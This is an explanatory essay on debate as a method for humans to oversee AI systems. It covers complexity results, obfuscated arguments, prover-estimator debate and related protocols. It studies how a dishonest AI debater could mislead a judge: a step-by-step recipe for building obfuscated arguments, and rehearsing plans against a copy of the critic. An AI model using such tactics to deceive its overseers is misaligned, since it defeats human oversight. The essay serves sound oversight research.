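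With uncertain judgements like these, the honest debater is guaranteed only a 3/5 chance of winning, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise it. The judge's work depends on a number K, which limits how far the final answer can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. If changing every judgement by one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most two points, K = 2 is enough. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but for a fixed K it doesn't grow with the length of the check. It can still be very large. With the constants in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, one objection requires about 20 million answers when K = 1. They also published a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants.

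In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest debater won more often when the dishonest one had to commit to one claim. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest one. The programs planned their moves by search with full access to the judge, so the result is weak evidence about debaters who don't know how their judge will react.

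Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest program would have needed to show a blank pixel where an 8 has a stroke, and the rules didn't allow that.

### Plans that no attack defeats

Many claims about safety are partly existential and partly universal. "There is a plan that no attack defeats" says that some plan exists and then says something about every attack. Imagine a security team that can configure a network in 2³⁰ ways, and an attacker who can choose from 2⁴⁰ attacks. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if network q with plan x survives attack y, and 0 if it doesn't. The judge can work this out for any one plan and attack. The claim is then

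∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Irving and colleagues give each quantifier, "there is" or "for every", a turn in the debate. A argues that there is a plan that survives every attack, and chooses a plan. B sees the plan and chooses an attack, and the judge works out whether the plan survives it. If the claim is true, A can choose a plan that survives every attack. If it is false, every plan has an attack that defeats it, and B chooses that attack. With perfect play the right side wins, and the judge examines only one of about 10²¹ pairs of plan and attack.

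A longer debate can settle claims with more alternations between "there is" and "for all". For example, letting A repair the network after the attack adds another "there is".

| Turns | Form of the claim | Questions that perfect play can answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the questions of this two-quantifier form |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

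The last row is their main theorem. Its proof uses the standard result that every question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a polynomially long chain of alternating quantifiers, followed by a check that takes polynomial time. The two debaters take turns choosing values for the quantified variables, and the judge does the check.

One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose debater A claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Debater B knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so B challenges it. A now has to split that half, and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. B challenges the range from 12 to 15, A claims one prime in each half of it, and B challenges 14 to 15. A is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that A's numbers add up at each stage and that 15 is 3 times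 5.

Each challenge halves the range, so 200 challenges are enough for all numbers up to 2²⁰⁰. But A and B have to know how many primes each range contains. At this size, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than a bounded debater could run. The unlimited debaters in their analysis could run it, but Irving and colleagues describe the results as analogies because they don't expect any system that people can train to solve all of PSPACE.

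With bounded debaters, "no attack defeats this plan" becomes "no attack that B can find defeats this plan". A is also limited to the plans it can find, so the debate tests whether A can find a plan that survives the attacks B can find. A may lose because it missed a good plan, or win because B missed an attack.

The same thing happens with everyday questions. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about where to go on vacation, in which A says Alaska and B wins by naming somewhere better. With perfect play, A has to open with the best destination, but when the debaters are bounded, A only needs one that B can't improve on. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant says that such gaps are common whenever the task is to find the best of something. The proposed remedy is to give one debater more resources, then the other, and see whether the verdict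 changes. This would expose attacks that B could find with somewhat more effort, but not those that would take far more.

A high detection rate may not protect the judge if A can rehearse. Suppose A drafts 1,000 plans, all of which can be defeated, and B finds the winning attack on any given plan with probability 0.99. B will miss the attack on about ten of them. If B's failures on different plans are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is more than 99.99 per cent. If A can test its plans on a copy of B that makes the same mistakes, it can present a plan the copy failed to defeat and win almost every time. The judge would then be wrong to put f = 0.99 into the formula, because A has selected a plan for which f is close to zero.

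Longer debates also give the honest side more chances to fail. If it needs the right move on each of ten turns and finds it with probability 0.9 each time, it gets through all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Its actual chance of winning may be higher, because a dishonest opponent may also miss opportunities.

Irving and colleagues note that if A is much stronger than B, A may be able to tell lies that B can't refute. They suggest using the same trained model for both sides, and perhaps letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. B might then find an attack that A already knew about. But if neither copy can find the attack, equal strength doesn't help. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obfuscated arguments show that earlier protocols fail even when bounded debaters are equally powerful. Doubly-efficient debate works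 for bounded debaters but solves a more limited class of problems.

The same limit appears in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which considers how to keep a witness secret during oversight. A lemma in that paper applies only if the honest opponent runs in polynomial time.

### How much the judge has to read

Even if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a debate would be of little use if the judge had to read an enormous transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly. The paper proves that, for an input of n bits, this number grows only like log n for exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long piece of advice that depends only on the input's length.

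The method resembles the invoice debate. The judge's check is written as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's location, output and two inputs, which takes about log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates.

The paper gives around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That fits a circuit of about a million gates, for which the formula gives 23. If the check needed a trillion gates, the formula would give 43, which is still very few queries for an input that size.

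These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, list as an open problem whether the judge can still read this little when the debaters have limited computation. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), which studies judges with very little memory, also assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

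In the code review, B would name a crashing input, A would write out the gates of the check, and B would point to any false entry. If the check has a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits whether the program has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs or 2⁴⁰⁰. The number is the same in both cases because the theorem assumes that B can find the crashing input however many inputs there are.

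## When a witness is known to exist but nobody can find it

A debater can sometimes prove that a witness exists without being able to produce it. For example, in a room of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 dates. But finding two who do requires asking people for their birthdays.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a much larger example. It turns a file into a string of 256 bits. There are 2²⁵⁷ files that are 257 bits long and only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so at least two files must have the same output. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and they designed SHA-256 so that nobody could find one. The standard general method, hashing files until two outputs match, takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second.

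Suppose the question is whether SHA-256 has any collisions. The honest debater says it does, and can prove it with a two-line counting argument that most judges could follow. Under the rule "show a witness or lose", it still loses because it has no colliding pair to show.

### A composite number with unknown factors

The number 8051 is composite, and a pair of factors would be a witness. A debater can use Fermat's little theorem to prove that it is composite without finding any factors. The theorem implies that if p is an odd prime, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.

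The proof starts by doubling each number from 1 to p − 1 and taking the remainders on division by p. These remainders are the original numbers in a different order. For example, when p = 5, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 become 2, 4, 1, 3. The product of the doubled numbers therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of the original ones. But the first product is 2ᵖ⁻¹ times the second, so 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1.

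To test 8051, the honest debater computes the remainder when 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ is divided by 8051. This takes only 12 squarings and 8 doublings if the debater reduces the result modulo 8051 after each step. The remainder is 2274. If 8051 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 8051 is composite. The calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97.

The dishonest debater claims that 8051 is prime. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, about 89.7 here, so the debater has to defend the claim that no number from 2 to 89 divides 8051. It repeatedly halves this range, as in the earlier debate about counting primes, and each time claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater then chooses which half to challenge.

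| Split | First claim | Second claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no factor from 2 to 45 | no factor from 46 to 89 | second |
| 2 | no factor from 46 to 67 | no factor from 68 to 89 | second |
| 3 | no factor from 68 to 78 | no factor from 79 to 89 | second |
| 4 | no factor from 79 to 84 | no factor from 85 to 89 | first |
| 5 | no factor from 79 to 81 | no factor from 82 to 84 | second |
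| 6 | no factor from 82 to 83 | 84 is not a factor | first |
| 7 | 82 is not a factor | 83 is not a factor | second |

If the honest debater picks the false claim all seven times, the judge divides 8051 by 83 and the honest debater wins. After one wrong pick, every later claim the dishonest debater makes is true. An honest debater that guesses has a 1 in 128 chance of winning.

To win every time, the honest debater would need to know at each split which half contains 83, and anyone who knows that has found 83. Any reliable method for winning this debate is therefore also a method for factoring numbers.

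With 8051 this hardly matters, because anyone can try all 88 candidates. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A computer can show in a fraction of a second that it is composite, with a little over two thousand squarings. But its square root is around 2¹⁰²⁴, so the honest debater would have to pick correctly about 1,024 times in a row. It would succeed by guessing about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

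In their version, the dishonest debater chooses a number X so that a prime factor below X seems about as likely as one above it. It claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong and that it doesn't know which.

More time doesn't help much either. One participant in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that there is a very wide gap between finding nothing and finding a prime factor. An honest debater that searches ten times as long will almost certainly still not find one.

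Barnes told Filan about a rule meant to help honest debaters direct the debate towards a flaw. A debater can give up a small part of its score to choose which claim comes next. If it knows where its opponent's mistake is, it gets those points back when it wins. A dishonest debater that attacks a sound argument keeps giving up points and never recovers them. But the rule depends on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. In the debate about 8051 it doesn't know, so it would give up points up to seven times and usually lose anyway.

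### The same objection to a correct proof

The honest debater also has its own argument that RSA-2048 is composite. In Barnes and Christiano's example, it reports the result of a primality test and defends the test in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any "composite" result is correct. The dishonest debater replies that one of these steps must be wrong but it doesn't know which, just as the honest debater said about the claims on either side of X.

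If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they eventually reach a single small step. One debater says the step is correct, and the other says it is very probably correct but might not be. Every such step in the honest argument is correct, and so are almost all of those in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano call the dishonest version an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and a few bad steps make it invalid. Neither debater knows where those steps are, and the argument is too long for either to have much chance of finding one by searching.

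Spot checks don't help the judge much. If exactly one of an argument's 10,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

A critic who says that some step of an argument is wrong makes an existential claim, and the false step is its witness. A defender who says that no step is wrong makes a universal claim. The two burden-of-proof rules therefore apply here too.

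| Argument | Right side | Critic must show a false step or lose | Defender must show that every step is right or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 has no factors | critic | defender wins (wrong) | critic wins |
| Long correct proof | defender | defender wins | critic wins (wrong) |

Each rule gets one of the two cases wrong. In the earlier example of faulty programs, the honest debater could lose because it didn't know whether a crashing input existed. Here both debaters know which answer is right, but the judge still can't find out from them.

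Calling these debates a draw doesn't solve the problem either. A dishonest debater that expects to lose could then force a draw on any question by producing a long argument. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method is unusable if its debates keep ending in draws.

### Debates about physics

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. Two debaters who understood a problem from the book *Thinking Physics* argued for different answers before a judge who didn't understand it. One problem was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and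 decide.

In the early debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or changed the meaning of its words. "The iceberg", for example, could include the air inside it at one point and only the ice at another. The researchers responded by making debaters break their arguments into short claims and focus on one at a time. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. These rules make it harder for the dishonest debater to avoid a flaw that the honest debater has found, but they don't help the honest debater find one.

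One debate was about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction it had to, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also argue the opposite from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which should make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Like the primality test, her perpetual motion argument showed that there was a mistake without showing which step contained it.

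Barnes and colleagues want the debate to come down to one small claim, so that the judge doesn't have to compare two large arguments as wholes. A judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues doubt that such comparisons would work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

They also give a counting example in which a small lie is hard to locate. Suppose two debaters can count the primes in a short block of numbers exactly but can only estimate the count for longer ranges. Both know the exact total for a range of 1,024 blocks, and the dishonest debater overstates it by 8. When it splits the range, it estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates slightly so that they add up to the false total. The count for each half is then too high by about 4, too little for the honest debater to detect with its own estimates. After ten splits the debate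 reaches a single block. If the estimates were good enough that only about eight blocks have a wrong count, an honest debater that chose a half at random at each split has about a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one of them.

### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

In their later work, Barnes and Christiano deliberately wrote obfuscated arguments for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They laid out each argument as a tree with the dishonest answer, such as "it speeds up", at the top. That answer is supported by smaller questions, whose dishonest answers are supposed to imply it. Each smaller question may be split further in the same way. The argument is flawed if some answer doesn't follow from those beneath it, or if a dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one.

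They could find no easy way to locate the flaw other than reading the whole tree. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained it. They think a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they studied, using roughly this recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should be something an honest debater might say, and substantial enough to support your answer.
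3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way.

"RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X" is a claim of this kind. Because the number is composite, X can be chosen so that the claim is about 50 per cent likely to be true. If the number were prime, the claim would be true for any X below it.

The recipe has an exact version in logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that nobody can settle, such as "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even". The dishonest debater claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which together imply F. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false, because F is false. If A is false, then A ⇒ F counts as true, because its condition doesn't hold. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

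To go deeper, the dishonest debater takes each claim P, chooses a new unsettled statement Q, and defends P with two further claims:

Q ⇒ P

(Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P

If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, the first if Q is true and the second if Q is false. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims but still leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. The honest debater can say only that whichever claim the debate reaches has about a 99.9 per cent chance of being true.

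### Why honest arguments look similar

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about their physics problems were also long and depended on every step, so a judge who rejected all arguments of this kind would reject honest ones too. One honest tree had about 30 nodes before they had expanded half of it. Another had more than 20 nodes when they had reached the bottom of only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose the second debate if the judge looked at one particular node, because they had not worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater would have had to go back and restructure that part of the argument.

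In the first honest tree, the largest disagreement at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. The debaters state probabilities because they may be uncertain, and Barnes and Christiano score those probabilities instead of only declaring a winner. If they only declared a winner, and a claim had a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater that said 99.99 per cent would beat one that said 98 per cent in 98 cases out of 100.

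A common scoring rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose the honest debater gives the claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96 per cent. The honest debater then scores 0.04 points more than the dishonest one if the claim is true, but 3.69 points less if it is false. The judge should therefore favour the honest debater only when more than 98.9 per cent confident that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano say that judges would often need to be at least 99 per cent confident, and that this is probably unreasonable to expect.

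In an obfuscated argument, the two debaters swap positions. An honest debater that knows one of 25 claims is false, but not which one, will give each claim a 96 per cent chance of being true. The dishonest debater gives each claim about 100 per cent, and 24 of the 25 are true. A judge confident enough to favour the honest debater in the first tree would favour the dishonest debater on almost every claim in this one. One reader of the post noticed this in the ball example, where the honest debater's probabilities were the same as those of somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false.

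The evidence that such arguments would fool judges is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the effect in experiments. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws, and they give no figures for how often judges fell for obfuscated arguments. The advantage is also less clear in debates without a fixed structure, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion. But people may just be bad at this strategy, and AI systems might be better at it.

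### Why only conclusions in MA can be trusted

With unlimited debaters, the original form of debate can settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, which extended this to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can confirm in exponential time. The hope was that real AI systems, despite their limited computation, would represent enormous arguments internally in clever ways and could spell out only the parts the judge needed to see.

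Barnes and Christiano now consider this too optimistic. They write that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a randomised checker can confirm.

A critic's silence is reliable evidence for an argument only if the critic could have found any flaw that mattered. For an arbitrary argument, the critic can be sure of finding such a flaw only by checking every step. A critic limited to polynomial time can check every step only if the argument is polynomially long. An argument of that length, with a judge who can check its steps but is occasionally unsure, is the kind of certificate that defines the complexity class MA.

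A reader of the post suggested in a comment that both debaters begin by writing out their full arguments in language the judge understands. Each could then quote a contradiction or an unsupported sentence from the other's text. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. That gives MA rather than PSPACE.

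The limit still allows claims whose witnesses nobody can find. "SHA-256 has a collision" and "RSA-2048 is composite" both have short arguments that a judge can check in full. But debaters can't settle every question in MA. For example, the two prime factors of RSA-2048 would prove whether the smaller one ends in 7, but neither debater can find them.

Debate can still save the judge much of the work within this limit. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters go through the whole check and the judge reads only the disputed step. Longer arguments may also be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that their conclusion can be false only if many of their steps are false. A random search then has a good chance of finding a false step. But Barnes and Christiano believe that the arguments for many important decisions are neither short nor robust enough.

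Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. A physicist may see almost immediately that a problem is easier to solve by thinking about energy than about forces. Explaining the answer without the physicist's concepts might take dozens of steps, and if one were wrong, the physicist's instinct might not help to find it. An AI system that has learned its own shortcuts would be in the same position. Even if it could reliably find mistakes in the longer argument, it might be unable to convince the judge that it could. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, is meant to get past this limit by having one debater give probabilities instead of identifying a flaw.

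### What a critic's silence is worth

Barnes and Christiano don't think the argument about RSA-2048 would fool anyone in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring a number of this size is very hard, while finding a mistake in a short proof about a primality test is much easier. The judge would then treat the other debater's failure to name a factor as almost no evidence that the number is prime, but treat a failure to point out a mistake as strong evidence that the proof is correct. One reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument, which the judge could do for a primality test.

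The two arguments differ in the detection rate f, here the critic's chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If f is 99 per cent for the primality proof, the critic's silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. For the claim about factors, f is practically zero, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. A judge who knows both detection rates can tell the arguments apart.

The judge of an unfamiliar 300-page argument might have no idea whether f is 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and so wouldn't know how much weight to give the critic's silence. The honest debater may not know f either, or may know it only from experience that it can't put into an argument.

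One participant in the discussion under *Debate update* suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An expert might be suspicious only because a certain way of setting up a physics problem feels messy after years of solving them, and a judge cannot check that feeling. Barnes told Filan that she might find some arguments about mechanics suspicious, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

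Obfuscated arguments may also be harder to construct than the factoring example suggests. A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the dishonest debater has to spread the doubt over many steps without making any step look much worse than the others. This is easy when the claim is about factors in a range of numbers, but it may be difficult in many other subjects, and debaters might be able to recognise those subjects. The post also considers having the critic pose planted test questions to check whether the defender can do what it claims.

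Barnes and Christiano reply to their own caveat that mathematicians have believed false proofs for years, even though these proofs looked nothing like a claim about the factors of a huge number. In 1989, for example, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper on ∞-groupoids, a type of mathematical structure. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument implying that the paper's main result was false. But he could not say where the proof went wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in his counterexample. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

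## Replacing the search for a flaw with probability estimates

An honest debater who can't find the flaw in an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to contain it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol in which such estimates are enough. The main theorem in the original preprint had an error, and a corrected version in July 2026 changed the condition on the arguments that the protocol can reward.

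### How the protocol works

The two debaters have different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends its answer, while the estimator only gives probabilities. The estimator begins by saying how likely the prover's claim is to be true. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
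2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It can make these conditional, for example "90 per cent if the first subclaim is true".
3. A computer works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
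4. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover gains or loses by the same rule. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds carry more weight, and the prover also gets a small starting reward in proportion to the probability the estimator assigned to the prover's answer.

Suppose a prover correctly claims that a four-step proof is correct. The prover splits the proof into halves, then splits one half into its two steps. If the estimator assigns a probability of 100 per cent throughout, it gives up only the starting reward of 1/8. The table shows what happens if the estimator instead gives the proof a 20 per cent chance of being correct and keeps its later estimates consistent with that.

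| Stage | Estimator's probability | Weight | Prover's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 20% | 1/8 | 0.025 |
| Split into halves | 60% for each half | 1/4 | 0 |
| Split into steps | 80% for each step | 1/2 | 0 |
| A person checks one step | none | 1 | 0.2 |

The estimator claims an 80 per cent chance that exactly one half is wrong, so it gives each half a 60 per cent chance of being right. It spreads the remaining doubt over the steps in the same way. The person then finds that the chosen step is correct, and the prover, which said that 80 per cent was too low, gains 0.2. Its total is 0.225, more than the 0.125 it would have gained from an honest estimator. If the estimator had told the truth about the halves, the prover would have gained the 0.2 at that point, because the true values for the halves are inconsistent with the estimate for the whole. The estimator can halve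 its error in each round, but the weights double, so it never benefits from lying.

### One hidden false subclaim

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. In the earlier protocols, the honest debater had to choose a step to attack and would be right once in a hundred debates. Here the honest estimator gives the whole argument a 100 per cent chance of being wrong and each step a 1 per cent chance of being false.

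The prover has to choose a step and a direction. If it says that 99 per cent is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when the step is false. Its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. The starting reward is also zero, because the estimator assigned the prover's answer a probability of zero.

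The estimator needs conditional probabilities to do this. If it treated the 100 steps as independent, its estimates would imply that the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being right, which contradicts its opening estimate. With four steps, it can assign the first a 3/4 chance of being true, the second a 2/3 chance if the first is true, the third a 1/2 chance if the first two are true, and the fourth a zero chance if the first three are true.

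In general, with q subclaims, the estimator assigns each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to at most 1/q².

A prover that knows all 100 steps are correct does better against the same estimates. It can choose any step, say that 99 per cent is too low and gain 0.01 every time. In the debates about RSA-2048, a critic could make the same objection to a correct proof and to an obfuscated argument. With probability estimates, the two provers earn different rewards, because only the one with the correct proof knows that every estimate is too low.

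However, in practice, small errors by the person can easily cancel a difference of 0.01. If the person rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, the honest prover's average gain of 0.01 becomes an average loss of 0.01.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares a dishonest prover to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can say where they are. The reviewer, like the estimator in the debate, can give low probabilities to the programmer's claims about the function. The programmer then has to offer better evidence, such as tests that together make the code believable even if no single test is conclusive. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the burden of proof is on the prover.

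### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. Let x be the question, L(x) the right answer, A(x) the prover's answer and V the prover's total reward after d rounds. The number ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to small errors in its subclaims.

For completeness, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its way of splitting claims must be ρ-stable, a condition defined below. If each of these requirements holds for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions, then for at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest prover has an expected reward of

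E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

however powerful the estimator is. For soundness, every prover strategy has an estimator that limits the prover's reward, averaged over the questions, to

E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where P[A(x) = L(x)] is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin of error. This part requires neither stability nor a prover that can answer its own subclaims.

A prover that is always right therefore earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while an estimator can limit a prover that is right 90 per cent of the time to 0.9/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus the margin. If the margin is small enough, the prover earns more by always being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a second theorem from this. If each requirement for completeness fails on at most 1 per cent of questions, a prover that has settled on its best strategy will be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent.

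The estimator in the soundness proof gives probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Similarly, when a good weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days, and on about 30 per cent of any group of them that a critic knows how to pick out. The estimator can be wrong about some subclaims, as long as the prover can't predict its mistakes.

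The theorem covers questions in NTIME(T) ∩ coNTIME(T). For these questions, the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a checker can verify in T steps with the help of human judgement. The theorem therefore doesn't cover whether a program crashes on some input if proofs that it never crashes are too long to check in T steps, and probability estimates don't change that.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover cases where a short proof exists but the prover can't find it, as with questions about the factors of RSA-2048, because the prover then can't answer its own subclaims.

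### "All" and "at least one"

Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, and the errors may depend on one another in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main claim then comes out wrong with probability at most ρε.

This definition treats the two quantifiers very differently. The comparison that follows is a calculation from the definition, not a claim in the paper.

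Suppose the main claim is that all q subclaims hold, and it is true. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability ε of being the only false one. Each estimate is then off by ε, but the main claim comes out wrong with probability qε. The error can't be larger than this, because the probability that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so ρ = q.

Now suppose the main claim is that at least one of q subclaims holds, and only the seventh does. The main claim can come out false only if the seventh subclaim does, which has probability at most ε. So ρ = 1, however large q is.

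With ten subclaims and errors of one percentage point, the estimator can therefore be wrong by 10 percentage points about "all ten hold" but by only 1 about "at least one holds". Over three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/10⁴, or 0.0001, for "all" and 1/1⁴, or 1, for "at least one".

Smaller splits don't solve the problem with the universal claim. Three rounds of ten-way splits cover 1,000 cases, while two-way splits need ten rounds to cover 1,024, with ρ = 2 and a guaranteed reward of 1/2,048. For a proof that checks 2⁴⁰ inputs one by one, forty rounds of two-way splits would guarantee a reward of about one in 2.2 trillion.

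The prover earns the full reward for "at least one" only if it knows which subclaim contains the witness and chooses that subclaim in every round. The other nine contain no witness, so the true claim about each is another claim of absence, with ρ = 10 if the prover splits it further. A prover that knows only that SHA-256 has a collision would not know which subclaim to choose.

The weights also have to be set before anyone knows which answer is right. If some of the questions have no witness, the theorem requires ρ = 10 for all of them, so even an honest prover that has a witness is guaranteed only 0.0001.

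### A simpler protocol with the same limit

Li and colleagues have since found a protocol that works for the same kind of arguments without probability estimates. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic, which replaces the estimator, works out how much the conclusion depends on each answer and picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues with the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one.

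In the paper's example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most papers in a field support it, and the prover lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the assumption is not justified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed. A critic who picks a paper at random from the list will therefore find a false entry at least one time in four, so ρ = 4. But if the prover lists 50 out of 99 papers, one false entry could overturn the majority, so the critic would have to check all 50.

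For an "at least one" claim, the critic always picks the subclaim said to contain the witness, but for an "all" claim it has to pick blindly. Over d rounds, a lie about the main claim is exposed with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table compares the two protocols over three rounds.

| Form of the claim at each split | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward with an estimator | Chance that the critic exposes a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
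|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one subclaim holds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most hold, and the prover says two thirds do | 4 | 1/256 | 1/64 | 191 |
| All ten hold | 10 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 | 2,995 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box and every case needs its own judgement. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, the judge and critic together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. For a universal claim over 1,000 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is at least 800 queries. This holds even if the judge and critic can see the whole argument in advance and ask the prover anything.

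The newer protocol's guarantee is stronger in two ways. It holds for each question, while the theorem about estimators concerns averages over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas how good an estimator is depends on the prover it faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

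### True arguments that depend on every step

The estimator's protocol gives an honest prover little or no reward for true but fragile arguments. The original preprint required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. Beth Barnes pointed out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this ruled out any proof in which every step must be correct. The corrected condition allows such proofs, but they have ρ = q and therefore earn very small rewards.

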